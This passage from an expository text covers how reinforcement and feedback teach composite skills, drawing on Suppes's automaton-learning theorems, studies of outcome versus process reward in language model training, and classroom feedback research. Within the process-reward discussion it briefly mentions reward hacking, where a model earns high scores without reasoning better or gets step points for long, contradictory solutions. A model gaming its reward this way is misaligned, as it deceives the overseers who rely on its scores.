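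Examples of the complete task improved the models' results, but examples of the separate skills made them worse. When the number of examples of each skill rose from 2 to 30, one 13-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy fell by 7.5 percent. The models tended to match the query to one kind of example and perform only that skill, and they did so more often when the prompt contained more examples of it. Liu and colleagues improved the results by rewriting each single-skill example as a complete task with a missing step, which showed where the skill belonged. Most of these models were already old in 2025, and a newer one was less affected on average, partly because it had nearly mastered the easier tasks. The experiment also tested only examples in a prompt, which do not change a model's weights. Still, the models could perform each skill and had examples of both in the prompt, but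 they could not recognize that the query called for both.

Another approach puts the combining outside the network. A *harness* is a program around a language model that controls what the model reads and what happens to its output. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) examines one called the Recursive Language Model, which keeps a long text outside the model's input. The main model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a separate call of a language model, and combines the answers. For example, to count the questions about places in a list of thousands, the code can send short batches to be labeled and then count the matching labels. A longer list needs more batches, but each call still gets a short, familiar problem.

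Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model by GRPO on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, training texts had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and two items to find, while test texts had two to four million tokens and eight items. Without a harness, the model often earned more reward on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the recursive harness, reward on the long tasks closely followed reward on the short ones. The skill also carried over from finding texts with a similar writing style to finding similar mathematics problems. A harness that let the model write code but not call other models did well when code alone could solve the problem, but worse when each piece needed reading and judgment.

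In these experiments, training adjusted only what the main model wrote, so the reward taught it how to divide the work, while the labeling relied on skills it already had. Fodor and Pylyshyn would not be surprised that the result was systematic, since a computer program applies the same operation to every piece, which is the classical mechanism they recommended. But the model had to write a program that suited the task itself, and reward made it better at that.

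### What the objection predicts for reward

If the objection holds for models trained by reward, a model rewarded for doing A and then B should improve at that sequence but gain little at doing B and then A. Its success should depend on which combinations it practiced, as it did with "turn left" and "jump". Further reward for A and B separately should make each more reliable without closing the gap between practiced and unpracticed combinations, and could even widen it if the model becomes more inclined to do one and stop.

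A convincing counterexample would first have to rule out pretraining as the source of the skill. The experimenter would then withhold whole kinds of combination from training, including deeper ones than any the model practiced, because withholding a random sample tests very little. The objection would be seriously weakened if the model, without an outside program to join the parts, did about as well on the withheld combinations as on practiced ones of the same length. A gain of a few percentage points would not be enough, because a model with patchy skills can also improve a little on new combinations that happen to resemble old ones.

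Even that result wouldn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about architecture, because they could say that training had built a classical system inside the network. But they would then concede that reward can build one.

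## A proof that reinforcement can teach column addition

Anyone who can add two digits and carry can work out sums that nobody has set before. In *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata*, Suppes (1969) proved that reinforcement can teach rules of this kind to a learner that starts with no trained responses. Suppes, whose group at Stanford also taught children arithmetic by computer, was answering Chomsky's review of Skinner and the linguists who followed Chomsky. He said they claimed, without theorems or data, that conditioning could not even in principle explain any essential part of language learning. He argued only that this claim was false, not that children learn the way his model does.

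### Adding with two states

The proof is about rules that a *finite automaton* can carry out. This is an abstract machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states. It reads one input at a time, and the input and its current state together determine its next state. Suppes's adding machine also writes a digit at each step. It works from right to left, as children do, and its parts are simple:

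- The state *k* is the carry into the current column, either 0 or 1. The machine starts at 0.
- The input is the pair of digits (*m*, *n*) in that column.
- The output is (*k* + *m* + *n*) modulo 10, which means the last digit of the total.
- The next state is 1 if *k* + *m* + *n* is more than 9, and otherwise 0.

This is how the machine adds 47 and 15:

| Column | State | Input | Total | Digit written | Next state |
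|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 0 | 7, 5 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 1 | 4, 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

With two states and 100 pairs of digits, the whole rule fits in a table of 200 entries. The table is enough to add any two numbers, however long, because each new sum is a sequence of the same steps. Each number must begin with an extra zero to leave room for a final carry.

### A maze of any length

A learner needs something to serve as the state. Suppes used the learner's own previous response, and he explained the idea with a rat in a maze. At every junction the rat sees a black or a white card and turns left or right, and the trainer rewards it as follows:

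| Last turn | Card | Rewarded turn |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Black | Left |
| Left | White | Right |
| Right | Black | Right |
| Right | White | Left |

A black card therefore means "turn the same way as last time", and a white card means "turn the other way". The rat has to learn a response to each of the four combinations of card and last turn. The trainer can't teach it a single turn for each card, because a white card means the rat should turn right if it last turned left, and left if it last turned right, so rewarding one turn would undo the effect of rewarding the other. Once the rat has learned all four responses, the length of the maze shouldn't matter, since the thousandth junction presents one of the same four combinations as the second.

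Suppes's colleagues disagreed about whether a rat could learn to behave like a two-state automaton, but most were confident that a pigeon could. Diebold and Ebbesen then trained two pigeons to do so. The birds learned to respond to combinations and easily produced sequences of several hundred responses, with errors well under 1 percent. They didn't have to remember the state themselves, though, because an outside stimulus showed each bird what its last response had been.

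Children can get similar help with addition. Suppes noted that most teachers make beginners say the carry aloud, which turns the state into a response that the teacher can hear and correct.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppes proved that for any connected finite automaton, some stimulus-response model becomes isomorphic to it in the limit. *Connected* means that some sequence of inputs leads from the starting state to every other state. *Isomorphic* means that the model's responses correspond one to one with the automaton's states, and that the same input leads from any matching response and state to another matching pair. *In the limit* means that the probability of a complete match approaches 1 as training continues.

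The proof needs three main conditions. After every response, the teacher shows the learner the correct one. Every stimulus, including a special one that sends the learner back to the start, always has at least some fixed, nonzero probability of appearing. And when the learner has no trained response to a situation, it has some chance of trying each possible response.

Call each combination of a previous response and a current stimulus a pattern. The argument then runs like this:

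1. The learner either knows the correct response to a pattern or has no trained response to it. Since the teacher always shows the correct response, the learner never acquires a wrong one, and it never loses a pattern it has learned.
2. Take any pattern that the learner hasn't learned. Because the automaton is connected, a short sequence of inputs leads to it from the start.
3. Those inputs have some chance of turning up in that order. The learner also has some chance of responding correctly along the way, either because it knows the responses or because it guesses them.
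4. When the learner reaches the pattern and sees the correct response, it learns the pattern with a fixed probability *c*.
5. Multiplying these chances gives a number that may be tiny but is always above some fixed level greater than zero. The learner therefore can't go on missing the pattern forever.

If the product is one in a thousand, the probability that the learner still hasn't learned the pattern after 10,000 such opportunities is at most 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

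The theorem is a counterexample to the view that reinforced habits can't be recombined. It applies when a task divides into steps that each depend only on the current input and a small state. The learner can then handle any number of these steps in any order.

But the teacher has to supply every entry in the table. A learner of this kind that had practiced every pair of digits except 8 and 6 with a carry could only guess on that one. A child who understands that a carry is just one more to add wouldn't have to guess. The theorem therefore covers new sequences of practiced steps, but not steps the learner hasn't practiced.

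The proof also applies only to tasks that a finite automaton can do. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't check whether brackets match when they may be nested to any depth, or multiply two numbers of any length. Suppes acknowledged that his result covered only regular grammars, the simplest class, and planned to extend it. He had answered the claim that conditioning can't explain any part of grammar, without showing that it can explain English.

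### Errors in long sums

Real pupils make mistakes even after they have learned to add. Suppes's group had years of data from children who typed their answers at computer terminals, one digit at a time from right to left. At first the researchers predicted the difficulty of a sum statistically, from features such as the number of digits and carries. The predictions were fairly good, but Suppes pointed out in *Facts and Fantasies of Education* that they didn't describe how a child gets from the problem to the answer.

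The adding machine provides such a process if it sometimes goes wrong. Suppes gave it three kinds of error:

- *g* is the probability of writing the wrong digit for the total.
- *h* is the probability of failing to carry when there is something to carry.
- *e* is the probability of carrying when there is nothing to carry.

If the answer has *D* digits and the sum has *C* carries, the pupil writes *D* digits and moves to a new column *D* − 1 times, *C* of them with a carry. The probability of a completely correct answer is then approximately

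P(correct) ≈ (1 − *g*)^*D* × (1 − *h*)^*C* × (1 − *e*)^(*D* − *C* − 1)

This is an approximation because two errors can cancel. In 47 + 15, a pupil might forget the carry and then wrongly add 4 and 1 to get 6, which is the correct tens digit.

The table uses made-up error rates to show the effect of length. The careful pupil makes each kind of error a tenth as often as the careless pupil.

| Digits | Carries | Careless pupil: *g* = 1%, *h* = 5%, *e* = 1% | Careful pupil: *g* = 0.1%, *h* = 0.5%, *e* = 0.1% |
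|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 4 | 70% | 97% |
| 50 | 24 | 14% | 82% |

Both pupils use the correct rule throughout. Their scores fall only because small errors add up, as in the 30-action sequence discussed earlier. Checking whether errors per column increase with problem length is a better way to tell if a child or a transformer lacks the rule.

Under the model, *g* and *h* can be estimated separately. No carry enters the ones column, so the share of correct digits there gives 1 − *g*. The share correct in columns that receive a carry gives (1 − *g*)(1 − *h*). If pupils get 99 percent of the ones digits right and 94 percent of the digits in columns that receive a carry, *h* is about 5 percent.

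Suppes thought the model's main psychological weakness was that it left out perception. The machine receives the next pair of digits, whereas a child has to find it on the page. A child who loses their place more often in long sums would do worse than the formula predicts, even if they understood carrying perfectly.

### "Right" or "wrong" after the whole problem

Suppes's first theorem required *determinate reinforcement*, feedback that shows the correct response after each response. If a child gives the wrong answer to 7 + 5, the teacher says "12". With *nondeterminate reinforcement*, the teacher says only that the answer is wrong and asks the child to try again. In *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism*, Suppes (1975) considered the need for determinate reinforcement the theorem's central limitation, because a teacher can't correct a carry that the child doesn't say aloud.

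Suppes and his former student William Rottmayer proved a second theorem for nondeterminate reinforcement. In their example, a learner has to decide whether line drawings fit a concept, such as a triangle with exactly one side extended past a corner. Before answering "yes" or "no", the learner makes a series of unobserved internal responses. The teacher then says only whether the answer is right.

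If the learner's answer is right, each untrained stimulus it sampled along the way has probability *c* of becoming attached to the response the learner made at that point. Existing attachments don't change. If the answer is wrong, each attachment the learner used has probability *d* of dissolving. Suppes and Rottmayer showed that if some finite automaton can recognize the concept, such a learner can come to recognize it in the limit.

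This is close to an outcome reward, and like GRPO, it treats all the steps of an answer alike. A learner who answers "yes" for bad reasons will often be right by luck, and the bad steps may then become attached. One mistake in a long problem also puts every correct step at risk. The theorem holds because the learner can stop changing only when it makes no errors.

For the same reason, the guarantee is weaker. The learner gives the same answers as the automaton but may reach them by different internal steps. Suppes called this *behavioral equivalence*, in contrast to isomorphism. In the maze, for example, one rat could remember its last turn while another counted white cards in a cycle of four, turning one way on even counts and the other way on odd ones. Both rats would make the same turns at every junction, so a trainer who judged only the turns couldn't tell which method each was using.

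The second theorem also covers only classification. A finite automaton can check a completed sum column by column, so the theorem applies to a learner who judges whether 47 + 15 = 62 is correct, but as stated it doesn't apply to one who has to write the 62.

### Arbib on memory and the number of states

The computer scientist Michael Arbib thought the first theorem was less impressive than it looked. In his view, it follows easily from the simpler statement that a stimulus-response learner can acquire any fixed table of stimuli and responses. Arbib also denied that memory must return to the learner as part of its input, and said he had only described the mechanism that Suppes's proof uses.

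Suppes (1969), in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies*, replied that Arbib had assumed what needed proving. Suppes was right that his proof does more, since it derives the learning of a table from simple assumptions about conditioning. But Arbib had identified that the memory comes from counting the previous response as part of the stimulus. Learning an automaton is then learning a table, and the proof assumes that the learner can retain that response. Suppes suggested that the response might leave a trace or be internal, but he didn't show how reinforcement could create such a memory in a learner without one.

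Arbib also joked that behaviorists who wouldn't accept a few internal states were willing to accept an astronomical number of conditioning states. The two-state adding machine has more than 10⁶⁰ possible mixtures of learned and unlearned patterns, but a learner who acquires the patterns one at a time, without losing any, passes through only about 200 of them. Suppes compared this to flipping a coin a hundred times, which anyone can do even though there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes.

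Arbib had a better argument about systems with several parts. A plan made of eight components with four states each has 4⁸ = 65,536 overall states, and a learner that treats each one separately could not practice them all in a reasonable time. Suppes answered that nobody had proved that any mental task needs that many states, and that addition needed only two.

It was reasonable to ask for a proof, but the example exposes a weakness in the theorem. The eight components would have only 32 states in total if they were learned separately. The number rises to 65,536 because the learner has to relearn what each component does for every arrangement of the other seven. Suppes's learner reuses a step when the same state recurs, but it can't detect similarities between different states.

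### Nelson on outputs

The philosopher R. J. Nelson (1975) argued in *Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory* that Suppes's theorem covers only *acceptors*, which start in a fixed state and end by accepting or rejecting what they have read. It doesn't cover *transducers*, which produce outputs by a separate rule and need not start in a known state. This gap affects addition because, although the adding machine starts in a known state, the digit it writes is an output separate from its state.

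Suppes conceded that he had moved too quickly from states to outputs. Replying later to a similar criticism by David Kieras, he said the learner could simply have extra responses that serve only as outputs.

Addition fits the original theorem if we treat the digit and the carry as one response, such as "2, carry 1". With 20 such responses and 100 pairs of digits, the table grows from 200 entries to 2,000. The learner must find out what 4 and 1 make after "2, carry 1", and again after "3, carry 1", although the digit just written has no effect on the next column. Arbib's example requires the same kind of extra learning.

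Nelson also argued that we can't predict what some automata will do unless we know their complete history or their present state. For instance, someone who sees a pupil stop halfway through a sum can't tell what the next digit should be without knowing whether there is a carry.

### How long learning would take

Limit theorems guarantee that a learner will succeed eventually, but success might take centuries. The wait became a bigger problem as the theorems became more general. *Learning Theory for Probabilistic Automata and Register Machines* (Suppes, 1977) extended the result to classification problems that a computer program can solve within the learner's limits on registers and running time. The learner writes a program by choosing instructions at random, keeps it while its answers are right, and erases it after a wrong one. Since every attempt has some chance of producing a correct program,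 the learner will eventually find one.

Suppes worked out what this means for a small part of column addition, the routine for adding the first two digits. He assumed that exactly one four-line program is correct. A learner choosing only among the four instructions needed has one chance in 256 of writing that program. A learner choosing among eight instructions has one chance in 4,096. Suppes judged both probabilities far too low to fit almost any data from real pupils.

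He then showed how much the learner gains by solving the problem in parts. A concept might have three cases, each taking up to 10 lines to recognize, with four possible instructions for each line. Writing all 30 lines at once means searching about 4³⁰ possible programs. If the learner first learns a subroutine for each case, it searches about 4¹⁰ programs three times. It then combines the subroutines in a program of up to six lines, with seven choices for each line (the three subroutines and the four original instructions).

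| Method | Candidate programs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All in one piece | 4³⁰ | 1,150,000,000,000,000,000 |
| Subroutines first | 7⁶ + 3(4¹⁰) | 3,260,000 |

Subroutines reduce the search by a factor of about 350 billion. The figures count all candidates, not the correct ones, so they don't give the actual learning time. Suppes thought even this method would be too slow.

The saving also depends on two things that the reward doesn't provide. Someone has to know the three cases in advance and reward each one separately, and the learner must already be able to store a finished program and use it as a single instruction. The calculation shows why reusable skills are so valuable, but it doesn't explain how a learner becomes able to reuse them.

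Suppes acknowledged these limits in 1975, when he compared his limit theorems to the theory of what computers can compute in principle, which is of very little use to a working programmer. He wanted a theory that could estimate when a learner with a given background would make its last error on a problem. Wagner (1979), in *Application of Stochastic Learning Theory to Elementary Arithmetic Exercises*, found few if any earlier attempts to apply mathematical learning theory to classroom data, and set out to predict the scores of about 100 second-graders in Nicaragua on 26 weekly tests.

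In *Current Directions in Mathematical Learning Theory*, twenty years after the first theorem, Suppes still expected his program-writing learner to be much slower than most people and even many animals. His only practical hope within the theory was to arrange the learning as a hierarchy of fairly small tasks. More informative feedback would also help, and he pointed out that it can amount to the same thing. If a task is whatever gets reinforced, then a teacher who corrects every digit and every carry has divided addition into the smallest tasks possible.

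## Feedback on every step or only on the final answer

When a teacher corrects each digit as a child writes it, the correction comes within seconds, applies to one small step, and shows the right digit. "Immediate reward" can mean any of these three features, which can vary separately. For example, a teacher who hands back last week's sums with every digit corrected gives late feedback on small steps, while one who says "wrong" as soon as the child finishes a long sum gives quick feedback on a large step.

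| Training | Delay | What each piece of feedback covers | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skinner's machine | Seconds | One blank | The correct word |
| Supervised fine-tuning | None that matters | One token | The correct token |
| Process reward | None that matters | One step of a solution | A score |
| Outcome reward | None that matters | A whole solution | A score |

Delayed feedback matters in training a dog because the dog is soon doing something else. The delay hardly matters in training a model, because the training program stores every token of an answer and can adjust the probability of the first token as easily as the last.

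In the other two respects, supervised fine-tuning is closer to Skinner's machine than outcome reward is. It supplies the right response for every token, which makes it determinate reinforcement in Suppes's sense, while both kinds of reward only grade what the model wrote. It also lets the learner continue from the correct response after a mistake. A pupil who writes "filament" instead of "bulb" sees the right word before going on to the next frame, and a model in supervised fine-tuning predicts each token from the correct text before it, even if it would have written something else. With outcome reward, the model has to continue from its own mistakes. *Combining Hierarchical Cognitive Process with Process Supervision for Interpretable Scene Safety Understanding* (2026) counts next-token training as process supervision in a broad sense, but without error correction.

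### Delay in classrooms and laboratories

Feedback usually helps people learn. *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 studies and found an average effect of 0.48 standard deviations. Whether feedback has to be immediate is much less clear.

In 1988, Kulik and Kulik reviewed experiments on the timing of feedback and found that the best timing depended on the setting. According to Smith and Kimball's *Learning from Feedback* (2010), the review found that immediate feedback worked better in applied studies, but delayed feedback worked better in seven of the eight studies that used multiple-choice tests and retested people five to seven days later. One likely reason is that experimenters can make sure people read delayed feedback, while students who get last week's quiz back may just look at the grade.

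Butler, Karpicke and Roediger (2007) found the same advantage for delay in *The effect of type and timing of feedback on learning*. People read 12 prose passages and took a multiple-choice test on them, and those who got feedback later remembered more on a final test. Butler and colleagues attribute this to spacing, since delayed feedback presents the material again on a separate occasion. Lu, Sales and Heffernan (2021), in *Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback on Learning*, suspect that such results depend partly on the intervals between events. If everyone takes the final test on the same day, for example, people given delayed feedback have seen the answers more recently.

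*ManyClasses 1*, the largest classroom experiment on feedback timing, compared immediate feedback on assignments with feedback a few days later in 38 college classes and found no difference in later performance. The estimated effect was 0.002, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.05, and none of 40 characteristics of the classes and students reliably changed it. College students can reread the question when the feedback arrives, so they don't depend on a quick response as a dog in training does.

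### Showing the right answer

The content of feedback has a more consistent effect than its timing. *Focus on Formative Feedback* (Shute, 2007) describes a meta-analysis in which Bangert-Drowns and colleagues (1991) examined 40 studies and found generally weak effects. Telling learners only whether they were right had less effect than showing them the correct answer.

In the experiments by Butler and colleagues, people who kept choosing until they found the right answer learned as much as people who were shown it. This suggests that being told only "right" or "wrong" can be enough if the learner soon reaches the right answer. With a handful of options this takes only a few tries, but a model writing a ten-step solution has far too many possible answers to try them all.

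Bangert-Drowns and colleagues also found smaller effects when learners could look up the answer before responding. They attribute this to learners copying the answer instead of searching their memories. Programmed books let learners look ahead, but Skinner's machine didn't. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't allow it either, because the model assigns probabilities before the correct token is added to its input.

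### A ten-step solution with one mistake

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, defines the two kinds of reward for models as follows. An outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. A process reward adds up a score for each step:

R(process) = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ

Suppose a model works through a problem in ten steps and writes 6 × 8 = 46 in the seventh. It does the last three steps correctly, but because they use 46, its final answer is wrong.

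| Steps | Outcome reward | Process reward: does the step follow from the one before? | Process reward: does the result match a worked solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | No separate score | 1 each | 1 each |
| 7 | No separate score | 0 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 | No separate score | 1 each | 0 each |
| Total | 0 | 9 | 6 |

*Credit assignment* means working out which steps deserve the credit or blame for a result. Both process rewards mark the seventh step as the first mistake, but they differ on the three steps after it. The outcome reward gives the six correct steps the same blame as the mistake.

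Comparison with other answers can correct this. Suppose the model writes eight solutions with the same first six steps. Four continue with 48 and reach the right answer, and four continue with 46 and don't. Under GRPO, the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training raises the probability of the six shared steps four times and lowers it four times by the same amount, so those changes cancel. It also makes 48 more likely and 46 less likely, even though no one marked 46 as the error.

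Real solutions seldom share their first six steps word for word, so the changes cancel only roughly, and the model needs more samples. If all eight solutions contain 46, the model learns nothing from the outcome reward. A process reward that GRPO applied to each step separately would help only if at least one solution had a better seventh step.

### Scoring steps in practice

Early comparisons favored feedback on steps. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that on mathematical word problems, training on outcomes alone needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while feedback on steps greatly reduced reasoning errors. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of many solutions and used their judgments to train a verifier, a second model that estimates whether a solution is correct. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*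 (2023) puts the improvement over a verifier trained on final answers at about 8 percent. That improvement is in judging solutions, which is a different task from writing them.

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two rewards directly by training a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of steps whose results matched a worked solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the worked one. They also tried mixtures of the two rewards.

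| Reward | Correct answers, 1,319 problems (percent) | Well-formed reasoning, 45 problems (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model, answering directly) | 33.1 | 56 |
| Outcome only | 53.8 | 40 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3 | Not reported |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4 | Not reported |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1 | 60 |
| Process only | 63.7 | 22 |

Process reward alone produced the most correct answers, with accuracy ten points higher than outcome reward. But it also produced the worst reasoning, in solutions that tended to be long, with repeated steps and contradictions. The abstract nevertheless describes its steps as more valid. Adding a small share of outcome reward lowered accuracy by less than three points and was accompanied by much better reasoning, at least on these 45 problems.

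The experiment also doesn't isolate feedback on individual steps. The process reward is defined as one number for the whole answer, so GRPO still raises or lowers the probability of all the steps together, as it did with Fu and Liu's partial credit. The benefit may therefore come from ranking wrong answers by how close they were to correct, which would matter most for a small model that often fails.

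DeepSeek tried scoring steps while developing R1 but gave it up, for three reasons listed in its report. First, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Third, a learned scorer leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model finds ways to earn high scores without reasoning better. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the same trade-off. Checks on final answers are reliable but give little information, while learned step scorers give more but can be biased and easy to exploit. Its method tries to add step scores to GRPO while keeping the reliability of the final check.

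### Working out step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, final results contain the same information as step scores. This is useful to know because step scores are expensive and easy to get wrong.

Suppose each step has its own reward but the learner sees only the total. Given many different solutions, the learner can look for the step rewards that come closest to adding up to the observed totals. A shopper who had kept only the totals of many different grocery bills could work out the price of milk in the same way. Any method that needs step rewards can then use these estimates. When the learner uses them to predict how well some policy will do, the error is at most a constant times

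*H*^(3/2) × √(*C* × log(*M*/δ) ÷ *n*)

where *H* is the number of steps, *n* is the number of solutions, *M* is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. *C* measures coverage, meaning how much more often the policy takes any particular step than the data do.

The result matters because *C* refers to single steps. If there are ten steps with two options each, and the data were generated by choosing at random, a policy that always makes the same choices takes each of its steps twice as often as they occur in the data, so *C* is 2. It produces its whole sequence 1,024 times as often. Researchers had expected outcome feedback to depend on the larger number, which grows exponentially with length.

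The theorem is less reassuring for language models than it sounds. The learner may need 1,000 times as many solutions to keep the bound the same for problems ten times as long, even if *C* doesn't change. *C* probably will change, because a language model's state is everything it has written so far. Its state at the last step therefore identifies the whole solution, and the gap between 2 and 1,024 disappears. Learning from outcome feedback may then be no harder than learning from step feedback, but only because both are hard.

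Jia and colleagues also proved that a step's advantage, the change it makes in the chance of success, can serve as its process reward. If a model finishes a problem correctly in 60 percent of attempts from the end of step six, but in only 5 percent after writing 6 × 8 = 46 as step seven, then step seven scores −0.55. This reward has the same form as the potential-based bonus, with the chance of success as the potential. Rewarding each step with the chance of success itself, instead of the change, can lead to a worse policy. This method doesn't need anyone to judge the steps, but it does need extra attempts to estimate the chances of success.

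### How a final-answer reward favors long answers

Outcome reward can also make a model write out steps it used to skip. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied parity, or whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. Some of their training examples gave only the answer (1 for the string 1 0 1 1), and others gave the running result after each digit (1 1 0 1 for the same string).

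Each step of a long answer is easy to learn because it depends only on the previous result and one new digit, but learning to give the parity of 50 digits in one step is extremely hard. So after next-token training, the model's long answers were right and its short answers were guesses, and it gave the two in the same proportions as in the training data.

If the model always picks the most likely next token, it gives only short answers when fewer than a third of the examples are long. Let *p* be the share of long answers. A long answer always starts by repeating the first digit, and a short one matches that digit half the time. After writing the digit, the model is therefore more likely to continue than to stop only if *p* > (1 − *p*)/2, which means *p* > 1/3.

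Reward changes *p*, the share of long answers. A simple method keeps the correct answers and trains the model on them. This keeps all the long answers but only half of the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double in each round. Starting from 5 percent, the share of long answers rises to 9.5, 17.4, 29.6 and then 45.7 percent. When it passes one third, in the fourth round, the model's most likely answer changes from a guess to a complete and correct solution.

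Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model with a reward that checked the whole written answer. Transformers behaved similarly when the reward depended only on the final digit. With 50 digits and a quarter of the examples long, the model was still guessing after about ten million examples of next-token training. GRPO then quickly raised its accuracy to 100 percent. Training with reward also raised models' accuracy on five-digit multiplication from almost zero to nearly 100 percent.

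The model had learned the steps from the long examples before it received any reward, and reward then made it use them. When only a tenth of the examples for seven-digit multiplication were long, next-token training didn't teach the long method, and reward couldn't make up for that. The parity tests also used strings of the same length as those in training, so they provide no evidence about longer strings.

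### Easy problems in the training set

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that starts with only a slight tendency to take the right steps. The model reads a starting letter and the links of two chains, such as A→B→C→D and W→X→Y→Z, with the links in any order. It then writes letters until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward if that chain is the one it started on. Starting from B, it should write C and then D, but the reward depends only on the D.

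At first the model sometimes goes backward or jumps to another part of the chains. Suppose it has a 10 percent chance of jumping at each step, otherwise moves forward, and is equally likely to finish at either end once it has jumped. It will finish at the correct end about 86 percent of the time from three steps away, but only 50.3 percent of the time from fifty. At that distance, a better first move barely changes the reward, so training barely reinforces it.

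The proofs make this precise for a simple one-layer transformer. If a fixed share of the training problems start within a few steps of the end, the model learns to move forward from any position, even one farther from the end than any starting point in training. The time this takes grows with the square of the chain's length. If every problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model barely changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length. The easy problems, which start near the end, play the same role as the last link in backward chaining.

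Experiments with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model gave similar results. The model had to find the value of a variable in a system of equations and received a reward only for the right answer and format. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested it on problems of difficulty 15.

| Difficulty of training problems | Correct at difficulty 15 (percent) |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9 |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2 |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6 |

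The model trained on difficulties 1 to 10 did far better than the one trained only on problems like those in the test, but training only on very simple problems failed. Easy problems still helped in a separate comparison that kept the variety of difficulties the same. In a version where the variables formed a single chain, 98 of 100 correct solutions used the same efficient method, tracing the chain back and then calculating forward, though the reward did not require it.

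### When feedback on steps helps

Feedback on steps should help most when a learner rarely gets a whole problem right and someone can check the steps reliably. In the chain task, giving a point for each forward move would distinguish good first moves from bad ones even fifty steps from the end. Adding easier problems has much the same effect and requires checking only the final answer, so it is often the better choice when such problems exist.

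Feedback on every step may do little more than speed up a learner who already succeeds fairly often. Corbett and Anderson compared versions of a tutor for computer programming. One pointed out each error at once and made students fix it before going on, another only flagged errors, and a third gave feedback when students asked for it. Students with the first version finished the exercises fastest, but all three groups did equally well on the tests afterwards.

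Frequent feedback can do harm. In 1989, Schmidt and colleagues taught people a simple timed movement and gave them their results after every attempt or after every 5, 10 or 15. People who got results more often did better during practice but worse on a later test without feedback. Schroth found in 1992 that delaying feedback by up to 30 seconds made people learn a concept more slowly but improved transfer a week later. Shute suggests that learners come to rely on immediate feedback, which they don't have when they use the skill later. Feedback may also do harm by interrupting learners. Swart, Nielen and Sikkema-de Jong found in *Supporting learning from text* (2019) that feedback helped readers more when it came straight after a text than during the reading.

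A model can't come to rely on a process reward in this way, because it never reads its scores while writing. Supervised fine-tuning is a closer parallel, because the model always continues from correct text during training but has to continue from its own text afterwards. The danger with process reward is that the model learns whatever earns points for single steps, and a long, contradictory solution can earn many points.

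## Whether separately taught skills combine in people and animals

A pupil may correctly answer every frame about carrying and every frame about lining up columns and still be unable to do a sum. In the 1960s the American psychologist Robert Gagné tried to work out which skills a pupil needs for a given task and whether teaching them separately is enough. He began with the final task and asked what people would already have to be able to do to learn it from instructions alone. He then asked the same about each of those skills, until he reached ones he could assume the learners had. He called the result a *learning hierarchy*.

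### Subskills in mathematics

The idea grew out of an experiment with programmed instruction that Gagné and Brown published in 1961. Boys in the ninth and tenth grades learned to write formulas for the sums of number series. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, for example, the sum up to any term is twice that term minus 1. One group received the formulas and applied them. A discovery group looked for the formulas with the help of hints, and a guided-discovery group worked toward each formula by answering smaller questions. On series that were new to all the boys, the guided-discovery group did best and the group that had received the formulas did worst. Gagné and Brown thought this was because the smaller questions gave the boys practice in relating the terms to one another, which is also how to find a new formula, while applying a known formula takes only substitution.

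Some boys still learned much more from the program than others. Gagné (1968), in *Learning Hierarchies*, recalls suspecting that the slower ones lacked skills that the program required but didn't teach. He identified nine, and most had no obvious connection with number series. One was finding a number in a table from the letters of its row and column, and another was filling in the missing number in an equation.

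Gagné then tested seven new learners. Two could already do all nine subskills but not the final task, and the others lacked two to four subskills. He taught each learner any subskills they lacked and explained how to do the final task, without letting anyone practice it. Six of the seven then wrote formulas for four series they hadn't seen before.

The two learners who had every subskill from the start could not combine them until someone told them how. The other five got both new subskills and directions. Gagné had no comparison group that got only the directions, so we can't tell how much the subskills contributed.

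Two larger studies looked at whether pupils could learn a skill without its subskills. Gagné and Paradise (1961) used a program to teach pupils to solve linear equations, and Gagné, Mayor, Garstens and Paradise (1962) taught pupils to add positive and negative numbers. Phillips reports in *The Development of Optimal Instructional Sequences* that pupils who had the relevant subskills usually learned the next skill, while those who lacked them rarely did.

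The researchers checked each pair of neighboring skills by counting who passed and failed each one. The numbers in this table are made up.

| Lower skill | Higher skill | How Gagné counted it | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Supports the hierarchy | 70 |
| Fail | Fail | Supports the hierarchy | 20 |
| Fail | Pass | Contradicts it | 4 |
| Pass | Fail | Left out, as a sign of weak teaching | 6 |

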